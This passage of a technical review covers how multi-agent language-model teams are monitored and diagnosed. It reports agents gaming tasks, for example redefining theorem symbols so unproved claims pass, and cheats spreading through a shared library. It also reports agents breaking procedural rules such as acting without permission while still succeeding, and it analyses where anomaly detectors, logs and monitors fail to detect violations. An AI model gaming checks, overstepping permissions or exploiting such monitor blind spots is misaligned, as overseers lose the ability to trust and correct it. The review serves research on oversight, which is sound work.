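Vaid's results suggest that comparing agents with their peers will no longer flag cheating once it becomes common, though he did not test an anomaly detector. Suppose honest code is at position 0 on a line, cheating code is at 1, and a share q of the agents cheat. The average position is then q, so each cheating agent is 1 − q from the average and each honest agent is q from it. If 15 out of 16 agents cheat, the distances are about 0.06 for a cheating agent and 0.94 for the honest one, so a detector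 like XG-Guard would give the honest agent the highest anomaly score.

Real messages differ in many other ways, but if most agents cheated, the average would still shift towards their messages. Disconnecting the honest outlier could also make the problem worse, because its warnings can help. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, but only 12 did if an honest agent had posted a warning.

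Comparing each agent with the whole group might have worked in the large networks, where most agents were still honest on average. But about 57 of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted were cheating by the end, and a rule that flags only three agents would miss nearly all of them. Comparing each agent only with its neighbours could also fail wherever most of the neighbours cheated.

Cheating can also spread without reaching a majority. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a way to redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved claim became trivially true. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them. Comparison with peers might still have flagged the agents that cheated, because 86 per cent had not.

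Comparison with past runs has a different weakness. A detector trained before the cheating began could still flag it, but if engineers retrain the detector on recent runs without removing examples of cheating, it will learn to classify cheating as normal.

A written rule does not depend on how many agents break it. Vaid identified cheats with a program that checked the submitted code and test results, then had language models check the flagged cases without being told which experimental condition the code came from. In the first experiment, 78 per cent of the program's flags were correct. After Vaid revised the program, at least 99.4 per cent were correct in each of the next six experiments.

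## The decisive error: which agent caused a failure, and when

A detector may flag several actions in a failed run without showing which one caused the failure. A teammate may correct an early mistake before it does harm, and the action that looks worst may only repeat another agent's mistake. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model teams, describes how an invented fact or a misdirected message can spread through several rounds of conversation and make the source of the failure hard to find.

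Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. It resembles diagnosing a joint plan, but the evidence is a written trace instead of a formal model, and another language model usually reads the trace.

### The first benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the task this way in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and published Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by 127 teams. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled the teams for 126 runs, choosing agents and tools to suit each question. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web browser and a file reader. The CaptainAgent runs have at most 10 steps, while Magentic-One runs have up to 130.

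Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, they recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason, and noted whether they were certain. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and discussed these cases until all three agreed. They then checked each other's labels. This took about 84 hours of work, or 27 minutes per run. To decide whether a browsing agent had overlooked a fact, for example, they had to visit the web pages themselves.

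Zhang and colleagues then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to find the errors in three ways:

- All-at-once: the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- Step-by-step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the trace contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

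On average, all-at-once named the right agent most often, in 53.5 per cent of runs, and step-by-step found the right step most often, in 14.2 per cent. On the short CaptainAgent runs, all-at-once found the right step less often than random choice would have (12.5 against 19.1 per cent), even when the model had the correct answer to the question. On the longest Magentic-One runs, all three methods almost never found the right step.

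Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because most agents act several times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Zhang and colleagues also combined two methods, using all-at-once to choose an agent and step-by-step to search that agent's actions. On the Magentic-One runs, combining them raised step accuracy from 7.9 to 12.3 per cent but used almost nine times as many tokens as all-at-once alone.

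These early judges were more useful for a whole collection of runs than for a single run. Across all the Magentic-One runs, each of the three methods correctly identified the browsing agent as the agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer could use this result to decide which agent to improve first.

### Two definitions

For Zhang and colleagues, an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Let τ be a failed run in which agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust what comes after. This gives a new run, τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The decisive errors are

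C(τ) = {(i, t) | τ fails and τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ succeeds},

and the answer to the attribution task is the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the moment when the run could no longer be saved. Their failure step is

t* = min {t | every valid continuation of steps 1 to t ends in failure},

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at t*. They add that if a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent fails to do so. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) likewise asks when a failure became inevitable.

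A run with four steps shows the difference. Suppose a user asks what year a town's railway bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1987.

1. The planner asks the searcher to find the year and the checker to compare it with the source.
2. The searcher opens a page about the old road bridge and reports 1931.
3. The checker approves 1931 without opening the page.
4. The writer, which sees only the approved result, answers "1931".

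If the searcher had reported 1987, the checker would have approved it and the writer would have passed it on. The checker could also have saved the run by opening the page and sending the searcher back. Under the first definition, the searcher is responsible because its mistake came first. Under the second, the checker is responsible because it could still have saved the run after step 2, but the run could not be recovered after step 3.

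Small changes to the example change the answers.

| What happened | Earliest saving correction | Failure becomes inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| The checker approves the wrong year without opening the page | searcher | checker |
| The same search error, but the team has no checker | searcher | searcher |
| The planner names the wrong bridge, and the checker sees only the planner's instruction | planner | planner |
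| The planner names the wrong bridge, and the checker also sees the user's question | planner | checker |

Both definitions need some interpretation. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the first mistake in any failed run decisive, even if another agent soon corrected it. The adjustment would also remove the later mistake that caused the failure. Most later papers instead let the run continue naturally from the corrected step.

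The second definition has the opposite problem. A language model can produce almost any text, so the writer might ignore the checker and answer "1987" from memory. If that counts as a valid continuation, failure is never inevitable before the last step, so the definition works only if the agents keep to their roles.

Because the two benchmarks use different definitions, a judge that blames the searcher would be right under Who&When's definition but wrong under the one used by Chen and colleagues. An engineer has reason to care about both answers, because the searcher reads the wrong pages and the checker approves anything, so both need repair.

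### From a correction to a responsible agent

The reasoning behind the first definition can be written as an argument:

1. At step t, the agent made a mistake, and it could have acted correctly on the information it had.
2. If it had acted correctly, the run would have succeeded.
3. No earlier step meets both conditions.
4. Therefore, this agent is responsible for the failure.

Premise 3 is needed because several steps often meet the first two conditions, as the searcher's and the checker's do. *DoVer*, a 2026 paper on debugging teams by intervening in their runs, reports that several interventions can each repair the same failed task, and concludes that the search for a single responsible step is often ill-posed. Choosing the earliest step guarantees a unique answer, but it is a convention for breaking ties and doesn't show that the earliest mistake mattered more.

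Premise 2 fails when two errors are each enough to make the run fail. Suppose the searcher reports the wrong year, 1931, and the writer independently gives the name of the architect instead of a year. Correcting either error alone would not save the run. If a correction leaves everything else the same, then no step is decisive and no agent is responsible, which cannot be right. In such cases, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. That requires a measure of partial success, which a question with one right answer does not naturally have. The second definition works better here because, if the team has no checker, the run is bound to fail once the searcher has reported the wrong year, whatever the writer does later.

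In the case of the missed check, people can agree on what would have happened if the searcher or the checker had acted correctly, and still disagree about which of them to blame. Chen and colleagues blame the checker because catching the mistake was its job. This is a judgement about duties, so no experiment with corrections can settle it. In practice, if the checker is blamed every time, nobody can tell from the statistics how often the searcher is wrong.

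Finally, a language model may act differently when it runs again from the same point. Suppose the team succeeds in 4 out of 10 reruns from step 2 with no correction at all, and in 7 out of 10 with the searcher's report corrected. One successful rerun after the correction would then prove very little. A fairer measure of the step's effect is the difference

P(success | step t corrected) − P(success | step t run again unchanged),

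which is 0.3 here. Estimating it takes many reruns for every suspected step. The experts who labelled Who&When judged what a correction would have done by reading the trace, and most automatic methods do the same. Their conclusions are best taken as advice on where to look first for a repair.

### Dependency graphs and local checks

DCFA, the method of Wang and colleagues, tries to separate the decisive error from minor ones that the team could have recovered from. A language model first lists every step that looks wrong, with a reason for each. It then draws a dependency graph, in which an arrow from step p to step q means that q depended on p. An arrow needs to pass three tests:

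- p came before q;
- without p, q would not have happened;
- p was enough to bring q about.

The model answers the second and third questions by predicting what the change would do, without rerunning the team. It then proposes one step as the decisive error, based on the graph, the trace and the correct answer to the user's question.

A local check follows, because models often lose track of details in a long trace. A model writes a corrected version of every step. For each step i that it examines, the program joins the corrected steps 1 to i to the original steps from i + 1 onwards, and a model predicts the final answer Y⁽ⁱ⁾ of this mixed run. The score of step i is

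S(i) = cos(Enc(Y⁽ⁱ⁾), Enc(Y)),

where Y is the correct answer, Enc turns a text into a vector, and the cosine is higher the more nearly two vectors point in the same direction. The contribution of the step is

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1).

Suppose that, in the bridge example, correcting the planner's step leaves the predicted answer at 1931, and correcting the searcher's step changes it to 1987. The searcher's step is then credited with the whole gain.

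The program starts at the proposed step and follows the arrows in both directions, moving each time to the neighbour with the largest positive contribution. It stops when no neighbour has a positive contribution. A model then chooses the decisive error from the steps the program has collected.

In one Who&When run, a team had to find the missing character in a short program written in Unlambda. The answer was a backtick, but the team said "k". The browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and the assistant made up a solution at step 12. DCFA first proposed step 9, but the local check moved the blame to step 12, which matched the human label. Wang and colleagues explain that correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but would not have fully repaired the run.

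The score has some weaknesses. Because all the earlier steps are already correct in the mixed run, ΔS measures the effect of correcting a step in addition to those before it, which may differ from the effect of correcting it alone. The mixed run also keeps the original later steps, so in the bridge example it still ends with the writer's "1931", and the model has to infer that the writer would have written something else. Text similarity is also a doubtful measure for short answers, because an encoder can represent two years similarly even though only one is right.

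Wang and colleagues tested DCFA with six language models. Its average step accuracy was 44.8 per cent on the CaptainAgent runs and 20.7 per cent on the Magentic-One runs. The best earlier method they tried, ECHO, scored 32.3 and 16.7 per cent. ECHO summarises the trace at several levels and combines several analyses by vote. Most of DCFA's improvement came from the graph. The local check added less than three percentage points on average and increased the time per run from 32 to 300 seconds.

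DCFA's advantage over ECHO disappeared when Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reran ten methods under the same conditions with two newer models. DCFA found the right step in 37.5 per cent of all runs with one model and 36.4 per cent with the other, while ECHO found it in 40.2 and 44.0 per cent. But with one of the models, DCFA had the highest step accuracy of any method on the Magentic-One runs. The ranking of these methods evidently depends a good deal on the model they use and on details of the setup.

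### Following an error through the run

A step can contain false information without being the source of the failure, because the agent may have received that information. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) therefore reconstruct how errors spread, using a method called EMFA, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. EMFA first works out from the user's question what a successful answer would need, then finds the step where the failure became visible, usually the one that gives the final answer.

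EMFA next divides the run into subtasks and records which steps used information from which earlier ones. It works backwards from the visible failure and keeps only the steps whose information could have reached that point. A language model then reads these steps in order and notes where an error enters, where a later step passes it on or changes it, and where an agent corrects it.

This would miss a team that keeps trying the same thing without making progress, because no false information has to pass from one step to the next. A separate search looks for such loops and for the step that started or sustained the repetition. Each of the two searches yields at most two suspects. For each suspect, EMFA uses a model to judge whether a minimal correction would have prevented the failure. If several corrections would have, EMFA applies rules about responsibility, such as how to divide blame between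 the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out. Like the rule about checkers, these rules are open to the objection that they express a view about duties.

Using GPT-4o, and without the correct answers, EMFA found the right step in 50.0 per cent of the CaptainAgent runs and 32.8 per cent of the Magentic-One runs. Without the search for loops, the CaptainAgent figure fell to 33.3 per cent. With three other models, EMFA reached only about 40 per cent on the CaptainAgent runs, so it depends heavily on GPT-4o, or on prompts that happen to suit it.

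*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar graph. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, a browsing agent retrieved a table that included *Demon Slayer*. At step 16, the assistant left that film out of its comparison, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The connections 12 → 16 → 19 show that the right information reached the assistant, so the error lies at step 16.

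To test whether the connections help, Deng and colleagues gave the judge the same suspected steps and evidence but removed the arrows and their explanations. Step accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7 to 40.2 per cent. The suspected steps included the labelled step in 83.2 per cent of runs, so DeFA had missed the labelled step before the final choice in about one run in six. It chose correctly in a little under two thirds of the other runs.

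### Trained models

Researchers can train a small model on labelled failures instead of prompting a large one. The model in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) has fewer than ten million parameters. An encoder first turns the text of each step into a vector. The model then combines each step with the steps before and after it, using separate weights for the two directions, because earlier steps help to show whether an action was wrong and later ones show what it led to.

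Next, ASCon builds a vector for each agent from the agent's role and steps, giving more weight to the more informative steps. It feeds these vectors back into the steps so that it can evaluate each action against the behaviour of the agent that performed it. Two small networks then estimate the probability that each agent and each step is at fault, and ASCon reports the agent and the step with the highest probabilities.

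Jiang and colleagues trained ASCon on 3,208 traces from TracerTraj and tested it on 790 others. It identified the right agent in 81.0 per cent of the test traces and the right step in 63.3 per cent, compared with 75.2 and 52.7 per cent for StepFinder, the best of the other methods. On Who&When, without further training, ASCon's accuracy fell to 45.7 per cent for agents and 20.1 per cent for steps. Much of what it had learned applied only to runs like those in its training data, as with the anomaly detectors that failed on a new benchmark.

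ASCon's estimates still helped a larger model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step in 22.3 per cent of the Who&When runs on its own and in 43.5 per cent when it was also given ASCon's estimates. The two together did better than either alone, presumably because the larger model could reject estimates that didn't fit the conversation.

Labels are the main obstacle to training. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step-level labels as costly and often ambiguous. Researchers can avoid the cost by planting errors in runs, since they then know where each error is. But a planted error may be easier to find than a natural one. On Who&When Pro, a later benchmark with planted errors, the simple all-at-once prompt found the right step in about 70 per cent of the runs that Deng and colleagues tested. With the same model, it found the right step in 17.9 per cent of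 runs on Who&When. Part of the difference arises because Who&When Pro accepts more than one answer for some runs.

### Scores in late 2026

The table gives percentage accuracy over all 184 runs in Who&When. The figures for random choice, the two GPT-4o prompts and EMFA are averages of the published results for the CaptainAgent and Magentic-One runs, weighted by the number of runs in each group. The second all-at-once result and the DCFA result come from the reruns by Luo and colleagues.

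| Method | Language model | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 23.7 | 14.4 |
| All-at-once (2025) | GPT-4o | 54.6 | 10.2 |
| Step-by-step (2025) | GPT-4o | 35.0 | 19.7 |
| All-at-once | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.8 | 28.3 |
| ASCon alone | none | 45.7 | 20.1 |
| ASCon as a hint | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.4 | 43.5 |
| DCFA | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54.9 | 37.5 |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 69.0 | 44.6 |
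| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3 | 46.7 |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3 | 52.7 |

Step accuracy has risen from about 20 to about 53 per cent in a year and a half, only partly because of better models. The all-at-once prompt worked much better with Claude Sonnet 5.5, but GLM-5.3-Flash, using the same prompt, found the right step in 9.8 per cent of runs, no better than GPT-4o. The scores are not strictly comparable, because some judges were given the correct answers and others were not.

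CoLFA, the method of Luo and colleagues, works back from the final result by following handovers between agents and distinctive numbers, names or quotations that recur. It shows the judge these linked steps in detail and the rest of the run only in outline. The judge then answers in a single call. This takes about 7,000 tokens per run, whereas DCFA used more than 100,000 in the same tests.

Long runs remain difficult for every method. DeFA's step accuracy was only 17.2 per cent on Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps. Luo and colleagues also used LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps. CoLFA found the exact step in 21.8 or 23.6 per cent of them, depending on the model, and came within five steps in about a third. Its average miss was 35 steps. It named the right agent about half the time, which may be the more useful result for an engineer with a trace that long.

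### What a fuller trace adds

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. In the bridge example, the checker's approval looks the same whether or not the checker saw the user's question, yet under the second definition the checker is at fault in one case and the planner in the other. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 runs and concluded that a developer could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone in at least 21 per cent of them.

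The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs by CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a program that repairs software. The record of each step includes the agent's full input, and each run comes with the team's configuration and a working copy of the system. The main judge could look up individual steps as needed and was given the correct answer or the test results.

| What the judge could use | Agent | Step |
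|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54 | 17 |
| Outputs and inputs, without the team's configuration | 57 | 23 |
| Outputs and configuration, without inputs | 56 | 19 |
| Complete trace | 66 | 30 |

Chen and colleagues report that complete traces improve the judge's accuracy by 22 per cent for identifying the agent and 76 per cent for identifying the step. In percentage points, the gains are almost equal, at 12 and 13. The relative gain for steps is much larger only because the judge started from such a low score. Finding the right step in 30 per cent of runs instead of 17 is still a substantial improvement, and developers can usually record the complete traces it requires.

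With a working copy of the system, the judge's guesses can also be tested. The judge lists up to three suspected steps and describes what each should have produced. The program then replays the run up to one of these steps, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and checks the next three steps. It stops there because many of these teams would fail later for other reasons, and chance differences build up as the run goes on. The replay therefore tests whether a correction improves the next few steps, but the first definition requires that the correction would have made the whole run succeed.

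Replays raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, or by about seven runs out of 220, and hardly changed agent accuracy. They cannot help if the decisive step is not among those suspected, and early errors are especially easy to overlook. In the Magentic-One runs, the judge found 8 per cent of the early decisive errors, 19 per cent of those in the middle and 52 per cent of the late ones. A bad division of the task at the start may have no visible effect until many steps later.

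### How far people agree

Every accuracy figure compares a judge with human labels, so the reliability of those labels matters. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between their three annotators before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators had complete traces, so missing information can't account for most of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues also describe dividing the runs among the annotators in this first round, so it is unclear how many runs had more than one annotator.

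In both Who&When and TraceElephant, the annotators discussed disputed cases until they all agreed. Their agreement gives each run a single label but does not show that the run had only one decisive error. If two annotators first chose different steps for good reasons, a judge that picks the step they later rejected scores zero, the same as for a wrong random guess. Accepting several answers when several corrections would work, as Who&When Pro does for some runs, scores judges more fairly and is probably more useful to the engineer.

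Nobody has yet shown that the single best answer leads to the best repair. Luo and colleagues say that testing this would require correcting the suspected steps and rerunning the teams. Attribution also starts only after someone knows that a run has failed, so it misses any run in which an agent broke a rule and still reached the right answer.

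## How much evidence a diagnosis needs

Agents often break rules while reaching a correct result. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. The agent reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921 it broke at least one procedural rule, most often by acting without a permission it needed. The share of successful runs with a broken rule rose from 11 per cent in the easiest settings to 45 per cent in the hardest. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found procedural violations in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent reaches a correct end state by violating mandatory constraints.

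Such counts are possible only if somebody can tell from the record of a run that the agent broke a rule. This is often difficult in a team because the rule may concern a step that nobody logged. Han (2026) asks in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* what evidence is enough to conclude that a team violated a particular rule for handling shared information.

### Two copies of one story

In Han's example, a team must choose between two verdicts, BETA and DELTA. Several agents send reports to an aggregator, and an admission step decides which reports count. Two independent reports, each with a weight of 2, favour BETA. Two other reports, each with a weight of 3, favour DELTA, but both are copies of one news-agency story, and the team's rule is to count such copies once. The correct total is therefore 4 to 3 for BETA.

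In one run, the admission step counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead 6 to 4. The team still answered BETA. The aggregator's instructions repeated the rule, and its recorded reasoning shows that it merged the copies itself. Failure attribution would skip this run, and the public transcript would not help, since a run with a working admission step could have produced the same one. The defect is visible only in the admission step's log, and it would start to matter as soon as someone shortened the aggregator's instructions.

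### Diagnostic contracts

Han defines a violation separately from the evidence that can prove it, and calls the two definitions together a diagnostic contract. The first part is a test p, where p(w) = 1 if the complete run w breaks the rule and p(w) = 0 if it does not. A complete run includes events that no log captured. The second part specifies when the contract applies, which facts about the task matter, which records are authoritative and when those records are complete. In the example, the observer has to know that the two copies share an origin, and the admission log has to cover every report in the decision.

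Han wrote contracts for four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Violation | Record that can settle it | Similar case that is not a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Required information never reaches the agent that needs it | That agent's actual input | The missing information made no difference to the decision |
| Admission | The team accepts or weights evidence against its rules | The admission decision and each report's origin | The team correctly rejects a suspicious report |
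| Shared state | An accepted item is lost, outdated or overwritten | The state before and after the update | The task does not use the changed item |
| Action | A correct decision does not become a valid action | The submitted action and its receipt | The decision was already wrong |

Let W(E) be the set of all complete runs that agree with the evidence E. The verdict is

- supported, if p(w) = 1 for every w in W(E);
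- ruled out, if p(w) = 0 for every w in W(E);
- unknown, if W(E) contains runs of both kinds.

| Evidence in the example | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Complete admission log in which both copies count | supported |
| Complete admission log in which the copies count once | ruled out |
| Public transcript only | unknown |

A missing record does not show that an event didn't happen. For example, if nobody logged the aggregator's input, an observer cannot conclude that a report failed to reach the aggregator. If the records contradict each other, the measurement is reported as invalid under the contract, with no verdict.

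### Why deleting records cannot reverse a verdict

Suppose somebody deletes part of the evidence E and leaves a smaller set, E′.

1. Every run that agrees with all of E also agrees with E′, which demands less. So W(E) ⊆ W(E′).
2. Suppose the verdict from E′ is "supported". Then every run in W(E′) breaks the rule.
3. By step 1, every run in W(E) breaks it too. W(E) is not empty, because the records in E are consistent, so the verdict from E is also "supported".
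4. The same argument works for "ruled out".

Deleting records can therefore only leave a verdict unchanged or make it unknown, so a verdict of "supported" or "ruled out" from the smaller set is always the verdict from the full set.

It also follows that if a few records, called a witness, are enough to determine the verdict, deleting any of the other records should not change it.

The proof requires that anyone who deletes a record also withdraw any claim of completeness that depended on it. If a log loses the line about the second copy but is still labelled "complete", an observer will wrongly rule out the run that happened. The proof does not cover forged or altered records.

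### One run, three continuations

To test a diagnosis, Han needed runs where the correct one was known. Han froze each run just before the mechanism acted and continued it from that point in three ways: unchanged, with the mechanism broken, and with the mechanism restored. Han did not rerun the team with a broken rule because the language models would write different reports the second time, and these could change the outcome.

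The main suite ran 72 test problems on each of four agent frameworks. This gave 288 runs with a broken mechanism, 72 for each type. Breaking routing, state or action always led to a wrong result, because the team then had no way to reach the right one. But when admission was broken, the team still answered correctly in 43 of the 72 runs.

Even this figure is probably too low. Of the 29 admission runs that failed, 24 had reached the model's output limit before giving an answer. With a much higher limit, 58 of the 72 were correct. The same effect appeared in a separate task, where an agent assigned work to others and 28 of 137 broken runs still produced the best possible assignment. These numbers don't estimate how often violations stay hidden in practice, because Han wrote the rules and the tasks. The share of hidden violations would presumably be lower for an aggregator without a copy of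 the admission rule in its instructions.

### What a language model does with the records

Han then asked a language model to diagnose the 288 broken runs. The prompt defined the four mechanisms but did not explain when evidence is sufficient. The model identified the broken mechanism in 26 per cent of runs from the public outputs alone, and in 63 per cent when it could also read the frameworks' internal records. The public outputs exposed little except rejected actions. The internal records exposed every routing failure, but the model still missed most of the admission and state violations.

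In a further test, the model received the same prompt but only the records that the contracts use. It found all 192 violations and made no false accusations in 192 clean cases. It did much worse when Han deleted decisive records. It gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases where the right answer was "unknown", and a deletion reversed its verdict in 138 of 1,152 comparisons.

When a second prompt stated the contracts and the three verdicts, the same model gave an unjustified definite verdict in only 53 of 533 cases and never reversed a verdict. Removing irrelevant records left its verdict unchanged in all 287 pairs that Han could compare. However, the model gave no valid answer for 22 per cent of the evidence packages, mostly where the correct verdict was "supported". Under the criteria Han had fixed in advance, the study's result was "inconclusive".

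The stability also did not carry over to another system. Han applied the second prompt to Co-STORM, an independently developed workflow in which language models hold a conversation to help a person learn about a topic. The model still answered "unknown" in all 28 cases where the decisive record was missing. But when Han removed only irrelevant records, the model's verdict stayed the same in just 13 of 28 pairs. These pairs come from ten tasks that differ from those in the benchmark, so they show that the problem exists but not how large it is.

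The suite is small in other ways too. All the diagnoses came from the same family of models, every run had at most one deliberately broken mechanism, and each team consisted of three sources, an aggregator and an agent that submitted the decision. Applying a contract to somebody else's software required reading the source code by hand. Han found four suitable mechanisms in three independent systems and rejected other candidates, usually because the software did not contain the rule the contract describes.

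Existing collections of traces rarely contain the necessary records. Han checked 156 traces from TraceElephant, which records agents' inputs as well as their outputs. None supported a finding of any of the four kinds of violation, nine ruled out a narrow type of routing failure, and the other 147 were inconclusive.

### Checking messages while the system runs

Checking some rules requires only the agents' messages. Runtime verification compares the events of a running system with a formal specification, and *RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) applies it to messages between agents. One component copies every message, a monitor compares the sequence with a protocol, and a special agent warns the others after a violation. The designers write the permitted sequences directly, whereas Dix and colleagues' post-office monitor had to generate all the intended plans first.

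Engelmann and colleagues use the example of a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. A user talks to an assistant agent, which consults other agents to check a proposed allocation. One rule requires the user to accept the checked proposal, decline it or choose one of a few other responses before changing the subject. Another requires that when one agent asks another a question, the next message must be the second agent's answer to the first. Taken literally, the second rule would also flag the assistant for consulting another agent before replying to the user, even though the system is meant to work that way. The researchers demonstrate both rules but give no accuracy figures.

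A monitor of this kind could not detect the double-counted news story unless the admission step reported its count in a message. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives the general condition. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor sees of a run τ, and let b(τ) be the correct answer about that run. An exact monitor exists if and only if

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

for any two possible runs τ and τ′. If two runs look the same but need different answers, better reasoning cannot help. Kaminka and Tambe's helicopter pilots faced the same limit when a teammate behaved identically under two plans.

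Ferrando tested the condition on a system that may send a report about an incident only after approval for that same incident. The monitor had to allow or block eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe. A second monitor checked the reports' content and destination throughout.

| What the approval monitor saw | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and reports, labelled by incident | 0 | 0 |
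| Approvals and reports without labels | 1 | 0 |
| Reports only | 0 | 2 |

Without the labels, an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looks the same as an approval and a report that both concern A. No report looks legitimate if the approvals are missing.

In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of missing records on a larger scale. They prepared 450 pairs of runs, and human annotators decided that in 398 pairs one run fulfilled a duty and the other violated it. In one pair, an agent had to repair a security setting and keep it in place until a deadline. Both logs record the repair, but in one run a later rollback undid it. When Yu and colleagues removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether a repair lasted or whether an agent received a message, the records of the two runs became identical in 328 of the 398 pairs.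 Restoring the evidence made the records differ again in 321 of those pairs.

The researchers chose evidence that they expected to matter, so the experiment does not show how often real logs lack it. They also had annotators judge 360 ordinary traces. The annotators found violations in 43 and none in 288, and left only 29 undetermined. A far larger share of traces remained undecided under Han's contracts, probably because the two studies looked for different things. In 29 of the 43 violating traces, an agent relied on an unsupported assumption, which a reader can often see in the messages, whereas Han's violations happen inside mechanisms that most systems do not log.

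### What the agent could have known

A complete log can also mislead an observer about whether an agent followed its rule. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a team in which one agent tests a change to a program and another, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The committer may merge if the tests have passed and it has received no report of a later failure. Suppose the committer receives a report that the tests passed. Another test then fails, and the committer decides to merge before the report of that failure arrives.

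The committer followed its rule, although a log sorted by sending time puts the failure before the merge and a monitor relying on that order would have blocked the merge. Bollig's logic evaluates such a rule using only events that the deciding agent could have learned about through a chain of messages. Each message carries a vector clock, which lists how many of each agent's events the sender knows about. Bollig proves that an agent's local check always agrees with the formal meaning of the rule, and has verified the central theorem in the proof checker Lean. The merged program may still be faulty, so the developers need to know about the late message, but they have no reason to change how the committer decides.

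### What an imperfect monitor can decide

Researchers on multi-agent systems studied these limits before language-model teams existed, as part of norm monitoring, where a norm is a rule that requires or forbids something. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) describes a monitor by a function m, where m(r) is the set of runs that the monitor cannot rule out when r is the actual run. The monitor detects a violation if every run in m(r) breaks the norm, and compliance if none does. Otherwise its verdict is "indifference". These are Han's three verdicts under other names. Han does not present the formal properties as new, but ties them to particular records in real software and tests whether language models respect them.

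If m(r) always includes the real run r, the monitor is sound, because r breaks the norm whenever every run in m(r) does. It may still be incomplete, because a single run in m(r) that obeys the norm is enough to prevent an alarm. Two monitors together can do better, since only the runs in m₁(r) ∩ m₂(r) remain possible. Suppose exactly one of robots A and B must be at the shelf. A camera that recognises only A can never tell whether the robots are obeying this rule, nor can one that recognises only B, but the two together always can. Checking whether a set of monitors is sufficient for a norm is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on every large system.

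A monitor can also infer actions it did not see. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) gives an example in which three robots move between offices, and no robot may enter an office that is occupied at the start of the move. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. At first, robot 1 is in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. In the first step, the monitor sees only robot 1 leaving a. In the next step, it sees robot 3 leaving a. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from e to a in the first step, which is a violation because robot 1 was in a when that step began.

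Robot 2 could have gone only to a or to e. Both were occupied, so either move would have broken the rule, and the monitor can prove the violation without knowing which one robot 2 made. An exhaustive search for combinations of actions takes exponential time in the worst case. Criado and Such also give a faster approximate method that considers each robot's options separately, and this method detects robot 2's violation.

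Obligations and prohibitions need different evidence. By Criado and Such's definitions, a monitor that sees only some actions can establish that an agent broke a prohibition, because one forbidden action is enough, but not that every agent obeyed it. With an obligation, the monitor can establish that an agent did what was required, but not that the agent failed to, since the action may have happened unobserved. Similarly, under Yu and colleagues' rules, one valid response shows that an agent fulfilled its duty, but establishing a violation requires complete records up to the deadline.

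### Changing the rule to fit the monitor

If a monitor cannot check a rule exactly, designers can improve the monitor or choose a rule it can check. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) work out how to choose such a rule. In their example, cars drive at 60, 70 or 80 miles per hour on a road with a limit of 60. The speed camera can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70. It detects a violation at 80, but the verdict is undefined at 60 or 70, so the camera can never confirm that a driver obeyed the limit.

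The camera divides the possible speeds into two classes, {60, 70} and {80}, and cannot distinguish speeds within a class. For any set of speeds φ, there are two approximations:

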